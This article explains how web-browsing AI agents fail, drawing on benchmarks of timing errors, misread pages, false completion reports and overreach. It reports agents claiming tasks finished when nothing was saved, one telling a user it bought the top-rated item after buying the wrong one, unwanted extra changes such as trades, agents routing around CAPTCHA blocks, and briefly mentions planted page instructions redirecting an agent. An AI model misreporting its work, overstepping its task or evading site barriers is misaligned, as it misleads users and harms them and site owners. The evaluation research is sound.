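# How browsing and form-filling agents fail: timing errors, misread forms, mishandled files and hidden page instructions

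## How does an agent see a page and act on it?

A browsing and form-filling agent is an AI system that operates websites and desktop programs for a user. The user writes a request in ordinary language, and the agent clicks, types, scrolls, uploads and saves until it reports that it has finished. The agent combines a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with a harness, the software that gives the model a view of the page, carries out the actions the model chooses, and ends the run. Because the model receives information about the page and acts on it only through the harness, the agent can fail even when the model chooses the right action.

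Ordinary users can already try browsing agents. Gemini in Chrome can compare products, make restaurant reservations and help book travel accommodation, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. OpenAI describes a ChatGPT agent that uses screenshots of its own virtual browser window to click buttons and fill out forms.

### One trip round the loop

Suppose a user asks for a ticket from York to Leeds on Friday morning for under £20, and the agent opens a railway's booking site. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes what follows as a loop in which the agent alternates between observing and acting.

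The harness first captures the page as a picture of the window, a text description of the controls, or both. It sends this to the model with the user's request and some record of the run so far. At this point, the page has a box for each station, a date and a Search button.

The model then chooses an action, such as typing "Leeds" into the destination box. It replies in text, usually with a little reasoning followed by the action in a fixed format. The harness parses the reply, turns the action into mouse and keyboard events or a browser command, and passes it to the live page.

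Then the harness captures the page again. A list of matching stations has opened under the box, and on some sites the typed text has no effect until the agent picks an entry from the list. The model gets this information only from the second capture. The cycle repeats for the date, the search, the choice of train, the passenger's name and the payment.

The model does not necessarily keep every view of the page. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent that receives the full text of its earlier thoughts and actions but only the five most recent screenshots. By the payment page, it may be relying on its own notes about the fare. Models can also request several actions in one reply. Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, gives the example of a click, some typing and a press of Enter, which the harness runs in order, stopping at the first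 failure. This saves time, but the harness stops only for failures it detects. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) warns that if a click misses without an error, the later actions run on outdated assumptions.

The loop ends when the model sends a completion signal, which is an ordinary message ("Your ticket is booked") in place of another action. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the guide to the company's equivalent for whole desktops, includes sample code that ends the run when a reply requests no action. A comment in the code equates this with completing the task. The other normal exit is a cap on the number of turns. The loop doesn't check whether a ticket exists. Anthropic cautions that Claude sometimes acts as if its actions had succeeded without checking, and OpenAI tells developers to check the saved result before reporting success. Both companies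 leave it to whoever builds the agent to add the check.

### What the model receives

Structured text comes from the DOM, the browser's internal tree of the elements that make up a page. An agent can send the model the whole tree, but this is wasteful. In *Building Browser Agents*, a report on running a commercial agent, Vardanyan (2025) shows a form field, "Total Weight (kg)", that takes more than 100 lines of HTML, the markup from which the browser builds the DOM. Many agents therefore use the accessibility tree, which browsers maintain for screen readers and similar aids. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) defines it as a subset of the DOM that contains only the elements relevant to presenting the content. In this tree the weight field takes only two entries, a heading and a text box marked as required and as having the keyboard focus. Each entry has a short reference that the model can use to specify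 which box to use.

The accessibility tree is only as good as the labels the site's developers wrote. Vardanyan found well-known form builders with unlabelled buttons controlling their date pickers and drop-down lists, and help text at the end of the page with no link back to the field it explains. The tree may also not show which of several stacked dialogs is on top. If a script draws a seat plan on a canvas (a blank drawing surface within the page), the tree may not list the individual seats. A reading of the tree can also leave out parts of the page. Anthropic tells developers to cap each reading at 50,000 characters, and the default reading omits elements outside the visible window. A required tick-box further down the railway's form would be missing until the model scrolled or asked for a fuller reading.

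Screenshots preserve the layout, colour, layering and seat plan that the tree loses, but they miss some open drop-down lists because the browser draws them outside the page. Han's agent clicked one such list nine times and gave up. Screenshots also leave out values that appear only when the pointer hovers over a chart, and everything below the visible part of the page. Small controls become harder to make out when the harness or the model's provider shrinks the image to fit a size limit. Anthropic calculates that a 16-pixel checkbox on a 3840-pixel-wide screen ends up about 5 pixels across in an image 1280 pixels wide.

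Even where a page has DOM text, that text isn't always accurate. Han found sites that store digits as obscure characters, which only the site's own font displays as numbers. A screenshot of such a page shows the correct numbers, but the DOM text doesn't contain them.

Many agents use both. Some receive the accessibility tree alongside a screenshot. Others receive a screenshot with a numbered label over each control and answer with the number, a method *ComponentBench* (2026) lists as Set-of-Marks. The labels work well on sparse pages, but Vardanyan reports that on a calendar with cells 24 pixels wide, they overlap until the image is unreadable. Combining sources recovers much of what each one misses, but it gives the model more text and images to process. No combination includes content the page hasn't loaded yet or information held only on the server.

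### How an action reaches the page

An agent can act on a named element, for example by telling the harness to click `ref_4`, the Search button. The harness keeps a table linking each reference to an element and acts on that element wherever it now sits, so the click still works if the layout shifts. Playwright, a widely used browser-automation toolkit, offers agents a version of this that needs no screenshots.

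After the page changes, a reference is no longer guaranteed to mean the same thing. Anthropic treats references as valid until the tab navigates or its DOM changes materially, and says its own service cannot detect a stale one. The harness therefore has to reject stale references and tell the model to read the page again. If a careless harness instead renumbers its references when a list of trains refreshes, a click meant for the 08:15 could select the 09:15 without any error. When an agent fills in a field, the application also has to register the new value. *EmbeWebAgent* (2026), a system for building agents into companies' own web interfaces, requires every action to update the application's internal state as well as the visible interface. Simulated keystrokes normally do both, because the page's scripts respond to them as they would to a person typing. A harness that writes the value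 in directly has to make sure that both are updated.

The model can tell the harness to click at screen coordinates, such as 640 pixels across and 380 down. This works on anything visible, including canvases and remote desktops. But the instruction doesn't record the intended target, so the click goes to whatever is at that point when it arrives. Typing is even more fragile because keystrokes go to whichever element has the focus. A click that lands just beside a date box can send the date to another field or nowhere.

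Accurate clicks also depend on correcting for any resizing of the screenshot, which the model cannot detect. In the template code that Han started from, the harness sent screenshots of 1920 by 1080 pixels, and the model provider's service shrank them to about 1440 by 810 before passing them to the model. The harness didn't convert the model's coordinates back to the original scale, so every click landed at three quarters of its intended distance across and down the page. A button that the model located at (284, 396) was really at (379, 528), because each number needed multiplying by 4/3. The agent clicked empty space and looked incompetent, though the model's aim was accurate to within a few pixels.

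Some agents instead write short programs, which can include loops and conditions, to operate the browser or desktop. OpenAI recommends this approach for its GPT-6 Astra model. The program still has to identify its targets by element or by position, so it has the weaknesses of whichever method it uses. It can also take many steps before the model sees the page again.

### Why the page is a moving target

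A person who sees an advert slide over a button can move the mouse, but an agent working from a screenshot doesn't see the change until the next capture, after it has clicked. The time between capturing the page and acting on it, called the observation-action gap, often runs to seconds because the model needs that long to compute a reply. Jiang and colleagues give the example of the Forbes homepage, which loads an advert shortly after its first rendering and covers part of the area the agent intends to click. The click then opens the advertiser's page. This can happen without an attack, because most modern sites keep changing as scripts run, timers fire and late parts arrive from the network, and browsers provide no standard way for an outside program to freeze a page while it decides.

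*EmbeWebAgent* advises waiting until the DOM settles before capturing the page, because a half-rendered page gives the agent a stale view. Waiting makes sense for a form that loads once, but it helps less on a page that never settles, such as one with a ticking clock or a rotating banner.

The records that count are the ones stored on the server, called the backend state. The railway's page holds a copy of some of those records from when the server last responded. The page may still show a fare of £18 after the fare on the server has changed to £24, and the last seat may have gone. Confirmation messages can also be wrong, because a script in the browser displays them and may do so when nothing has reached the server.

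*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) divides a web application into four layers where things can go wrong. The content already on the site may include a decoy record or a fraudulent email. The server's data may have a corrupted field. The network may return an error, an out-of-date answer or a false report of success. In the browser, the page may ignore a click or put a label beside the wrong box. The finished page combines the results of all four layers, so an agent often cannot tell from one view which layer is at fault.

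### Where failures enter

Researchers divide the loop in somewhat different places. Elnaffar and Rashidi (2026), in *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents*, separate failures of observation, grounding, execution and decision, where a grounding failure means attaching the right intention to the wrong control. Han looks only at the harness and asks whether it parsed the model's reply, executed the action, reported the effect and showed the model what it needed. For the train booking, the entry points are these:

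| Point in the loop | What goes wrong | On the railway's site |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The capture omits or garbles something the model needs | The open list of railcards is missing from the screenshot |
| Choice | The model has the facts and picks the wrong action | It selects the 18:15 for a morning journey |
| Execution | The right action misses, or the page ignores it | The date goes into the wrong box |
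| Files | An upload or download fails or is incomplete | The agent looks for the PDF ticket before the download ends |
| Untrusted content | Text on the page redirects the agent | Wording in an advert sends it to another site |
| Decision to stop | The model declares itself finished too soon | It reports a booking with the payment page still open |

Files have their own row because much of their handling happens outside the page. The operating system provides the window for choosing a file to upload, and Anthropic recommends attaching the file directly to the page's upload control. Downloads run in the background and may finish several actions after the click that started them, so the harness has to report the start and the end separately. Untrusted content arrives as part of an ordinary observation. The model receives both the user's request and the page's text as input, and a hidden instruction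 is text planted in the page to exploit this.

The visible symptom of a failure does not reliably show where it began. An agent may click the same spot repeatedly because its model reasons badly, its harness scales coordinates wrongly, or its screenshots cannot show a menu. Han describes a click inside an iframe (one page embedded in another) that worked, but the harness reported no detectable change, so the model abandoned the right approach. In another run, the model wrote out the rest of the task in a single reply, including invented responses from the website, and submitted an answer at the first step. That looks like a bad decision to stop, but the fix was to change how the harness parses replies, so that it now keeps only the first action in each one.

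### What counts as a failure

Yin and colleagues score their tests on the backend state, regardless of what the agent claims. A run fails if a required change is missing at the end, or if the agent has changed something it should have left alone. One of their tasks is to mark all five unread invoice emails as read. An agent that marks only four fails, and so does one that marks all five and an unrelated message, because leaving other messages untouched is an invariant, a condition that must still hold at the end of the run. For the train, the required change is one paid booking with the right date, route and passenger, at under £20, however the agent gets through the site. The invariants might include no second ticket and no change to the user's saved address.

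Not all failures cost the same, though. Reintjes, Chand and colleagues (2026), in *LegacyWorld*, compare what the agent reports with the state it leaves behind, which gives four outcomes:

- **Valid success:** the agent reports completion and the records are right.
- **Invalid success:** it reports completion and the records, or the answer it returns, are wrong.
- **Valid failure:** it does not complete the task but does no damage.
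- **Invalid failure:** it does not complete the task and leaves unwanted changes.

Their example of an invalid success comes from software for dental practices. The agent reported that it had added a patient and returned a plausible record, but the insurance number in the database was 4212505 instead of 1234567890. A valid failure is often preferable because someone can simply rerun the task, whereas with a wrong record, someone has to find the error before fixing it.

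A test based on this definition can only catch unwanted changes in the files and records it monitors. It also needs access to them, which researchers have on a site they host themselves but usually can't get on a real railway's site. The test has to check separately for disclosures that leave the site's records unchanged, such as an agent typing the user's card number into a fraudulent page.

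## Which failures are most common, and does the agent notice them?

Several research groups have counted the causes of failed runs, and their results differ. One group found that half the failures came from pages that did not load or that blocked the agent. Another found that in nine out of ten failures, the agent never reached a page it needed. A third found that three quarters were false completions, in which the agent reports that it has finished although a required change is missing. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what each group tested and where. The evidence on what agents notice is more consistent. They usually notice an obstacle that appears on the page, but often don't realize that a change failed to happen.

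### Why the counts disagree

In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small open-source agent on live websites and then read 100 failed runs by several versions of it. The tasks came from Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 popular sites. In 51 of the runs, the agent had trouble accessing the site because the page failed to load, the site refused entry, or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to block automated visitors) appeared. In 27, the agent reasoned badly or lacked some knowledge, typically on shopping tasks with several conditions, where it might get the price, colour and size right but overlook the rating. In 13, it clicked the wrong thing or missed a small control. The other 9 were mostly due to problems with the test, either ambiguous instructions or, in a few cases, a model judge (a language model that grades the record of a run) that marked a correct run as failed.

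The 51% share for access problems depends on the browser. Yang and colleagues obtained their official scores, including 67.0% success on these tasks, through a paid browser service that solves CAPTCHAs and keeps sessions stable. The 100 failures come from runs without it. Excluding access problems, reasoning accounts for 27 of the remaining 49 failures (55%), so reasoning errors, rather than access problems, are probably the most common failure with the service.

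Yang and colleagues reproduce a run that shows how easily a reasoning failure goes unnoticed. The user wants the closest five-star dentist to the postcode 98011. The agent types "dentist" into a health directory, applies the five-star filter and reports a dentist 0.2 miles away. Every step worked and the answer looks precise, but the run failed because the agent never entered the postcode and the site was measuring distances from Quincy, a different town.

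Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GTA*, found a very different mix of failures. They automatically generated questions from more than 50 public websites, and each answer needs facts from at least two pages. For one question, the agent has to find the combined price of two pairs of football boots and which pair has the better customer rating. In 90% of a sample of 100 failures, the agent did not reach all the pages it needed, often because it followed a similar-looking link or went round in a loop. In 40% it stopped early and answered from partial evidence, and in 40% it relied too heavily on the site's search box. Some failures fall into more than one category.

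These tasks were unlikely to produce Yang's mix of failures, because Huang and colleagues left out logins, form-filling and checkouts, and used preset rules to deal with pop-ups. Their agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. When people checked 100 of the automatically generated reference answers, they agreed with 87, so a few of the recorded failures may be correct answers that were marked against a wrong reference answer.

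In *BrowserArena*, Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) identified agent failures from users' complaints. They collected 109 tasks from 98 people, ran each task on two agents, and asked the person who had submitted it to mark the steps that went wrong. One clustering tool attributed 15 of roughly 220 cases to CAPTCHA and verification failures. A second tool, using the same comments, put 29 cases under the broader heading of blocked access, which included throttling. Repeated parsing errors were more common than either, at about a quarter of cases, but the paper followed up CAPTCHAs, pop-up banners and direct navigation, so its choice of follow-ups is weak evidence of which failures are most common.

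### Blocked pages and banners

A CAPTCHA can defeat an agent that chooses from a list of page elements, because parts of the puzzle may not be clickable elements in the DOM. To see what agents do when blocked, Anupam and colleagues wrote 220 tasks that required Expedia, a travel site that reliably blocked their system. Most of the five models looked for another route to the same site, and OpenAI's o4-mini tried the widest range of routes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went to a different website in 60% of the tasks, which might not satisfy the user, since every task named Expedia.

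Anupam and colleagues' counts of the tactics don't show how often any of them worked. It isn't clear that we should want them to work, because the site's owner put the barrier there to keep programs out. Yang and colleagues list circumventing bot detection among the possible harms of more capable agents. An agent that stops at a CAPTCHA and hands over to the user has arguably behaved well, even though most benchmarks would count the task as failed.

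The agent generally knows that it is stuck. Yang and colleagues searched their agent's written reasoning for phrases such as "access denied" and "cannot solve verification", and found them in 14.2% of steps at the start of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 23.7% later on. Keyword searches make mistakes, but the agent clearly wrote about these obstacles often.

Pop-up banners are a cleaner test of what agents notice. Anupam and colleagues ran 80 tasks on the BBC's website, which reliably showed a privacy banner, and used o4-mini to check the records for what each agent detected and did.

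| Model | Detected the banner | Closed it, where detected | Marked the task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.75% | 17.7% | 3.75% |
| o4-mini | 91.25% | 17.8% | 23.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.75% | 4.7% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | – | 53.75% |

DeepSeek-R1 was the only one of the five models that could not process screenshots. It never detected a banner, and it marked tasks as completed more than twice as often as any other model. Anupam and colleagues conclude that it misleads users, which may be too harsh. Their test recorded whether the agent said it had finished but did not check its answer. Some of those answers may have been correct, because a headline can be in the page's text even when a banner covers it on screen. The judge, o4-mini, was also one of the models tested, which could have biased the results. Still, the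 models that could see the banners mostly did not claim success, which suggests that DeepSeek-R1 did so more often because it could not see them.

The third complaint was that agents go straight to a guessed web address when a search would work better. Anupam and colleagues tried to reproduce this with 100 trivia questions, and it rarely happened. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 used Google every time, and only one run in the test went directly to Wikipedia. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 50 of the questions, which seems a bigger problem. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date.

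### The same task with one thing changed

Sorting and counting failed runs afterwards cannot separate their causes, because a hard task, an awkward site and a weak model can all produce the same failure. BreakingWeb, a benchmark published by Yin and colleagues in September 2026, addresses this with paired tests. Each agent attempts a task once on an unmodified website and once on the same website with a controlled change. The instruction, starting data and definition of success stay the same, so the difference between the two pass rates measures the effect of the change.

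There are 519 such pairs on seven self-hosted sites. Five imitate Gmail, Amazon, Reddit, Booking and the share-trading service Robinhood, and the other two are a patient portal and a site for managing university courses. The changes affect the four layers described earlier: the site's content, the server's data, the network and the browser. About 60% of the tasks involve a single layer, and the rest combine two or three.

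Yin and colleagues admitted a change only if it met five conditions. It had to be exactly repeatable, leave evidence that the agent could find, and be something a competent user could work round in a few extra actions. It also had to resemble something that goes wrong on real sites, such as a server error or a phishing email. Finally, recovering from it had to depend mainly on one kind of behaviour, so that they could group the results. The score depends only on the backend state.

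Six agents received the page as text and ran in the same harness. Their average pass rate fell from about 56% on the unmodified site to 33% on the modified one, a drop of 22.9 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the six, fell from 72.1% to 44.5%. Each agent failed 39.6% to 68.0% of the tasks it had passed on the unmodified site.

Some of those reversals must be due to chance, since an agent can pass a task once and fail it on a rerun with nothing changed. But chance should also turn some failures into passes, so counting those gives a rough estimate of its effect. Based on the published rates, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed about 156 tasks that it had passed before the site changed, and passed about 13 that it had failed. So chance explains only a small part of the drop. Yin and colleagues also repeated 56 of the tasks with two agents on three newly generated versions of the data, and performance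 fell in all six combinations.

The next table groups the changes by the main behaviour an agent needs to recover from them. The last column averages the drops that Yin and colleagues report for each of the six agents.

| Behaviour | What the agent has to do | Example of a change | Tasks | Average drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | Abandon a blocked path and try another | The server rejects a request because of a conflict | 80 | 33 |
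| Verification | Check that an action had the intended effect | "Saved" appears, but the server stores nothing | 73 | 33 |
| Grounding | Pick the right item or control from similar ones | Near-identical products appear beside the right one | 169 | 26 |
| Planning | Put the steps in order and revise the order | A prerequisite is missing | 52 | 16 |
| State tracking | Remember which steps are done | A list changes its order | 83 | 14 |
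| Patience | Wait, or retry at a sensible rate | Replies arrive late | 24 | 10 |
| Exploration | Find another way when the obvious one has gone | A button is hidden | 38 | 7 |

The small drops at the bottom of the table may understate how often these changes cause failures. The drop for exploration is small partly because the agents did badly on those tasks to begin with, so their scores had little room to fall. Of the exploration tasks an agent solved on the unmodified site, the change caused an average of 33.7% to fail. The patience figure is based on only 24 tasks. The averages also hide large differences between models. On planning, Gemini 3 Flash lost under 4 points, while GPT-5.4 lost nearly 29.

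The top of the table is more stable. Backtracking and verification stay at or near the top when Yin and colleagues merge some categories, remove one website at a time, or rerun a sample of tasks. But the two categories overlap. Several tasks labelled as backtracking, most clearly a product return, fail because the agent does not check a result.

### A return that never happened

One of the Amazon tasks is to return an item. On the unmodified site, the agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro submits the return, the server records it, and the run passes.

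In the changed version, the agent submits the same return. The benchmark's software intercepts the request before it reaches the server's records, discards it, and sends back the standard code for success, so the page behaves as if the return had gone through. The agent takes this as confirmation and declares itself finished at step 5, without opening the order to check whether its status has changed. The server has no record of the return, and the run scores zero.

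The agent had 35 actions left. It could have opened the order and seen that nothing had happened. Submitting the return again would eventually have worked, because changes of this kind let requests through after a set number of attempts.

A share-trading task includes both a failure that the page displays and one that it hides. The agent, again running Gemini 3.1 Pro, has to sell the worst-performing holding in a portfolio and buy more of the best. At step 4 the site returns an error, and the agent sensibly switches to a different order form. From step 11 the site returns a success code and the status "pending" without carrying out the trade. At step 22 the agent reports that both orders were successfully placed, although the page shows the word "pending". All eight checks on the account fail.

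Across the six agents, 70% of the 504 forged-success runs failed. The failure rate ranged from 62% to 94% by model, and GPT-5.4-mini had the highest. Yin and colleagues also varied the number of requests the site dropped before letting one through, from zero to three. Each additional dropped request lowered the pass rate for all three agents they tested.

False completion can also happen without a forged message. In another Amazon task, Claude Opus 4.7 had to order the best-value kitchen product among those with five stars. The changed site listed several near-identical products with the same rating. Opus sorted by rating, bought the first result, which was the wrong product, and told the user that it had bought the highest-rated item.

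### Three ways to fail

Yin and colleagues sort failed runs into three classes by how the run ended and the state it left behind. In a false completion, which they call a belief failure, the agent signals completion while at least one required change is missing. In an action failure, the run ends without a completion signal, usually after the agent has repeated the same action at least five times. In overreach, the agent makes every required change but also alters something it should have left alone.

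Yin and colleagues also ran three of the models as screenshot-only agents. The failure columns below show shares of the failed runs they could classify. The last column shows the share of failures among runs with a completion signal.

| Agent | Passed, unmodified | Passed, changed | False completion | Action failure | Overreach | Declared finished, but failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Text-based** | | | | | | |
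| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 44.5% | 71% | 3% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.2% | 42.6% | 73% | 2% | 24% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 35.1% | 77% | 2% | 21% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5% | 31.6% | 62% | 24% | 14% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3% | 28.1% | 79% | 17% | 5% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 33.1% | 15.2% | 83% | 2% | 15% | 85% |
| **Screenshot-only** | | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.7% | 15.8% | 37% | 63% | 1% | 65% |
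| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.1% | 13.1% | 28% | 72% | 0% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.2% | 5.6% | 66% | 33% | 1% | 94% |

For the text-based agents together, 75% of the classified failures are false completions, 7% are action failures and 18% are overreach. For the screenshot-only agents, 42% are false completions, 57% are action failures and under 1% are overreach.

Yin and colleagues explain the difference by how far each kind of agent gets. A text-based agent receives a list of controls with references, so it can nearly always do something to the page, and it tends to reach a point where stopping seems reasonable. A screenshot-only agent has to find each control in the picture and click it. Two of the three screenshot-only agents often couldn't, and clicked the same place repeatedly. They rarely got far enough to claim falsely that they had finished. The third, GPT-5.4, also passed hardly any tasks,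 but two thirds of its failures were false completions.

This explanation is plausible, but the two types of agent also get different feedback. In Yin's setup, the harness for text-based agents reports the last action, any error it caused and the current address. The harness for screenshot-only agents records all of this but doesn't pass it to the model, which therefore has less reason to stop clicking after an error.

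Some evidence suggests that such reports matter. Yang's agent also works from screenshots, but after each action its harness adds a line of text to report, for example, that a click had no visible effect or that a field contains something other than what the agent typed. When Yang and colleagues trained a version without these lines, its success rate fell by between 5 and 8 points on three sets of live-site tasks. Only 13 of the 100 failures they examined in the version with the lines were interaction errors. The models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with BreakingWeb, but some of the repeated clicking there probably comes from poor feedback as well as misread screenshots.

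Overreach gets less attention than false completion but may deserve more. It made up 40% of classified failures on the trading site, where it can mean an unwanted trade, and about 5% on the email site. Both figures are undercounts, because a run that missed a required change and also damaged something else is counted only as a false completion.

### How much does a completion signal tell you?

When one of the six text-based agents declared a run on a changed site finished, the run had failed 54% to 85% of the time, depending on the agent.

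This range includes cases of overreach, where the agent did make the requested change. Without those cases, by a rough calculation, something required was still missing in between 40% and 72% of the runs that agents declared complete.

Four of the six agents ended 99–100% of their runs with a completion signal. If an agent always declares itself finished, the share of its declarations that are wrong equals its failure rate. For these four, then, the signal carries almost no information, and the 54–85% of their signals that were wrong mostly reflects how often they failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared only about 65% of their runs finished, yet 55% and 58% of those declared completions had failed. That is no better than the two Gemini models, which declared nearly every run finished.

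The agents' instructions allowed them to report that a task was impossible, and told them to verify that the task was complete before ending the run. The instruction to verify was evidently not enough. Yin and colleagues suggest having the agent re-read the relevant records before it finishes. More time would probably do little for most of these agents, because they had ended their runs themselves.

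Unreliable signals of success also make it harder to benefit from retrying a task. Yang and colleagues gave their agent four independent attempts at each task, and at least one attempt succeeded on more than 90% of tasks. Retrying could help a user with a look-up task if something other than the agent's own report identified the successful attempt, but retrying a purchase may just buy the same item again.

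### How people did

To test whether the changes were a problem for agents in particular, Yin and colleagues asked people to do 140 of the tasks, with two attempts in a row at each. On the first attempt, the pass rate fell 10.0 points, from 76.4% on the unmodified sites to 66.4% on the changed ones. On the second, it fell 5.7 points, from 80.7% to 75.0%. A typical first attempt also took people 27% more clicks, keystrokes and other browser events on the changed sites.

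Yin and colleagues compare the agents with people's second attempts, which makes the agents' drop three to five times as large as people's. That comparison seems to favor people, because the agents had no practice run and kept no memory between runs. People's first attempts are a fairer comparison, and against those the agents' average drop is a little over twice as large.

The human figures are also rough. Four research collaborators did all the main runs, and their first-attempt pass rates on unmodified sites ranged from 60% to 89%. Different people did the two versions of each task, so some of the 10-point difference may reflect who did which version. But the gap between people and agents on the verification tasks is too wide to dismiss, even with small numbers. People mostly found the evidence that something had gone wrong, passing 85% of these tasks on the changed sites at the first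 attempt, while the six agents averaged about 35%.

### Does the 75% hold up?

The 75% share for false completions leaves out some failures. Yin and colleagues set aside 432 failed runs that fitted none of their classes, mostly because they went on for more than five steps and ended without a completion signal. Of these, 250 came from the text-based agents, all of them from Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Counting them lowers the share of false completions to 66%.

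The change is larger for the two Claude models. False completions drop from 62% to about 43% of Opus's failures, and from 79% to about 49% of Sonnet's. These were also by far the slowest agents, with Sonnet taking more than eleven minutes over a typical run, so the time limit may have ended many of the missing runs. Yin and colleagues took 36 runs in which Opus had failed at the 40-action limit and reran them with more actions and more time, and 28 failed again. False completion is still the most common failure for the text-based agents as a group, but its share is below three quarters.

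A program assigns the labels by applying a short list of rules in order, and no person reads the runs. This matters little for false completion, because the rule only checks whether the run ended with a completion signal while a required change was missing. Yin and colleagues split this class further, labelling a run "misleading success" if the agent's last piece of reasoning contained a word such as "saved", "confirmed" or "done". There are 1,454 such runs across all nine agents. The label doesn't establish that a false message fooled the agent, since an agent that bought the wrong product and wrote "done" gets the same label. Yin and colleagues call the split fragile and rely on the combined count of false completions.

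The larger problem is that nobody knows how often real websites behave in these ways. Yin and colleagues chose the changes and how many of each to include. Forged successes appear 210 times across the catalogue, often combined with other changes, and that many will produce a lot of false completions. The weakness extends beyond forged successes, because each text-based agent still drops by 10 to 19 points when the three largest families of change, including forged successes, are removed. But the 75% figure describes these agents on this catalogue, and an agent booking trains on a well-run site might have quite a different record.

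### Newer agents

The models in BreakingWeb came out between late 2025 and April 2026, and their makers have since replaced them. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, November 2026) tests newer models on 300 tasks across 20 self-hosted applications, including file storage, team chat, accounting, design and travel. Of these tasks, 79 depend on audio or video. GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 tied for the best score, 62.3%, each running in its maker's coding agent (Codex and Claude Code, respectively). Kimi 3.1 Pro scored 60.7% in the coding agent OpenCode.

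The 62.3% on WebArena-Pro looks like real progress, even though it is lower than the 72.1% that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored on BreakingWeb's unmodified sites. WebArena-Pro's newer tasks are evidently harder, at least in a general-purpose web-agent harness, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 30.3%, tied with Gemma 4 31B for the best result from that kind of agent. It is hard to say how much of the progress comes from the models and how much from the coding agents around them, since both changed together.

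Kerboua and colleagues also grade runs differently. Each task has a list of criteria, and a run passes only if it meets all of them. Some criteria concern the steps the agent took, so a run can reach the right result and still fail. When a criterion has no single unambiguous answer, a model judge may make the final decision.

A pass rate doesn't measure how many failed runs ended with a claim of success. The two best agents failed on 37.7% of the tasks. If they declare nearly every run finished, as four of the six text-based agents in BreakingWeb did, close to 38% of their completion signals on these tasks would be wrong. That would be clearly better than 54–85%, but partly because Kerboua and colleagues did not deliberately sabotage the websites.

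## What goes wrong when the page changes while the agent is thinking?

An agent can choose the right action and still fail because the page changes before the action reaches it. Programmers call this a race condition, meaning that the outcome depends on which of two events happens first. The kind that affects agents is known in computer security as time-of-check to time-of-use, in which a program checks something, the thing changes, and the program acts on the outdated result. For an agent, the check is the capture of the page, and the use is the click or keystroke that follows.

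### A late advertisement

The published example is the Forbes homepage, which loads an advert shortly after its first rendering. Jiang and colleagues break the failure into three moments:

1. The page finishes its first rendering. The harness captures it, and the model starts working out where to click to carry on reading.
2. While the model is computing, the site loads the advert, which covers part of the area the model is about to choose.
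3. The harness clicks the chosen point. The browser passes the click to whatever is on top there, which is now the advert, and the agent lands on the advertiser's page.

The model chose correctly for the page it received, and the site did nothing unusual.

Plenty of changes like this do no harm, so Jiang and colleagues give a condition for the ones that do. Let $s_c$ be the state of the page at the check and $s_u$ its state at the use. Let $\mathrm{Bind}(a, s)$ be the element or value that an action $a$ refers to when the page is in state $s$. The action goes wrong when

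$$s_c \neq s_u \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_c) \neq \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_u).$$

The error occurs when the page changes and the same action then refers to something else. On Forbes, the chosen point was on the article when the agent checked the page, but on the advert when the agent clicked. If the advert had loaded in the margin, the page would still have changed, but the click would have worked.

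The second half of the condition implies the first, since an action's target can't change unless the page does. Separating them is still useful because a program can easily detect that a page has changed, but working out whether the change affects a particular action is much harder. Most of the problems with the remedies come from this difference.

### How often does this happen?

The observation-action gap is long enough for a lot to change. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured it for an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 on ten tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work. The gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Ten tasks is a small sample, but Jiang and colleagues report a similar 5 to 15 seconds for a typical reasoning step.

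Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* that on ordinary desktop software, the screen often changes between an agent's screenshot and its action, but usually not where the agent is aiming. They recorded ten frames a second while an agent running the model MiMo-V2.6-Flash attempted 100 OSWorld tasks, three times each. The screen changed noticeably before the action on 17.4% of steps. For actions aimed at a particular spot, the area around that spot changed only 1.2% of the time. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, gave almost the same figures (17.2% and 1.1%).

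Su and colleagues also used 49 tasks from DynaCU-Bench, where the pages move constantly. *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026) introduced this set of browser tasks, which involve live dashboards, rotating carousels, games and short-lived notifications. With no safeguard against outdated targets, the target area had changed in 15.9% of aimed actions.

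These figures only approximate the share of actions that came to mean something else, because they count changed pixels around the target. If the price beside a Buy button rises, the button's own pixels may stay the same. A harmless animation inside the button would count as a change, so the true share could be higher or lower.

### Ten agents on pages that change

Jiang and colleagues created DynWeb to test agents under controlled conditions. It has nine pages they built and five cases on real websites. They ran ten open-source agents, collected around the end of 2025, on all fourteen. For each kind of case, an agent failed either all of them or none.

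| What changes | Built pages | Real sites | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | A pop-up covers a link; an advert rotates; a late advert pushes an item down | Carousels on the eBay and Amazon homepages | 7 of 10 |
| Data | A ticket price, share price, stock level or auction bid changes | A share quote, a Bitcoin price, a shared spreadsheet cell | 10 of 10 |
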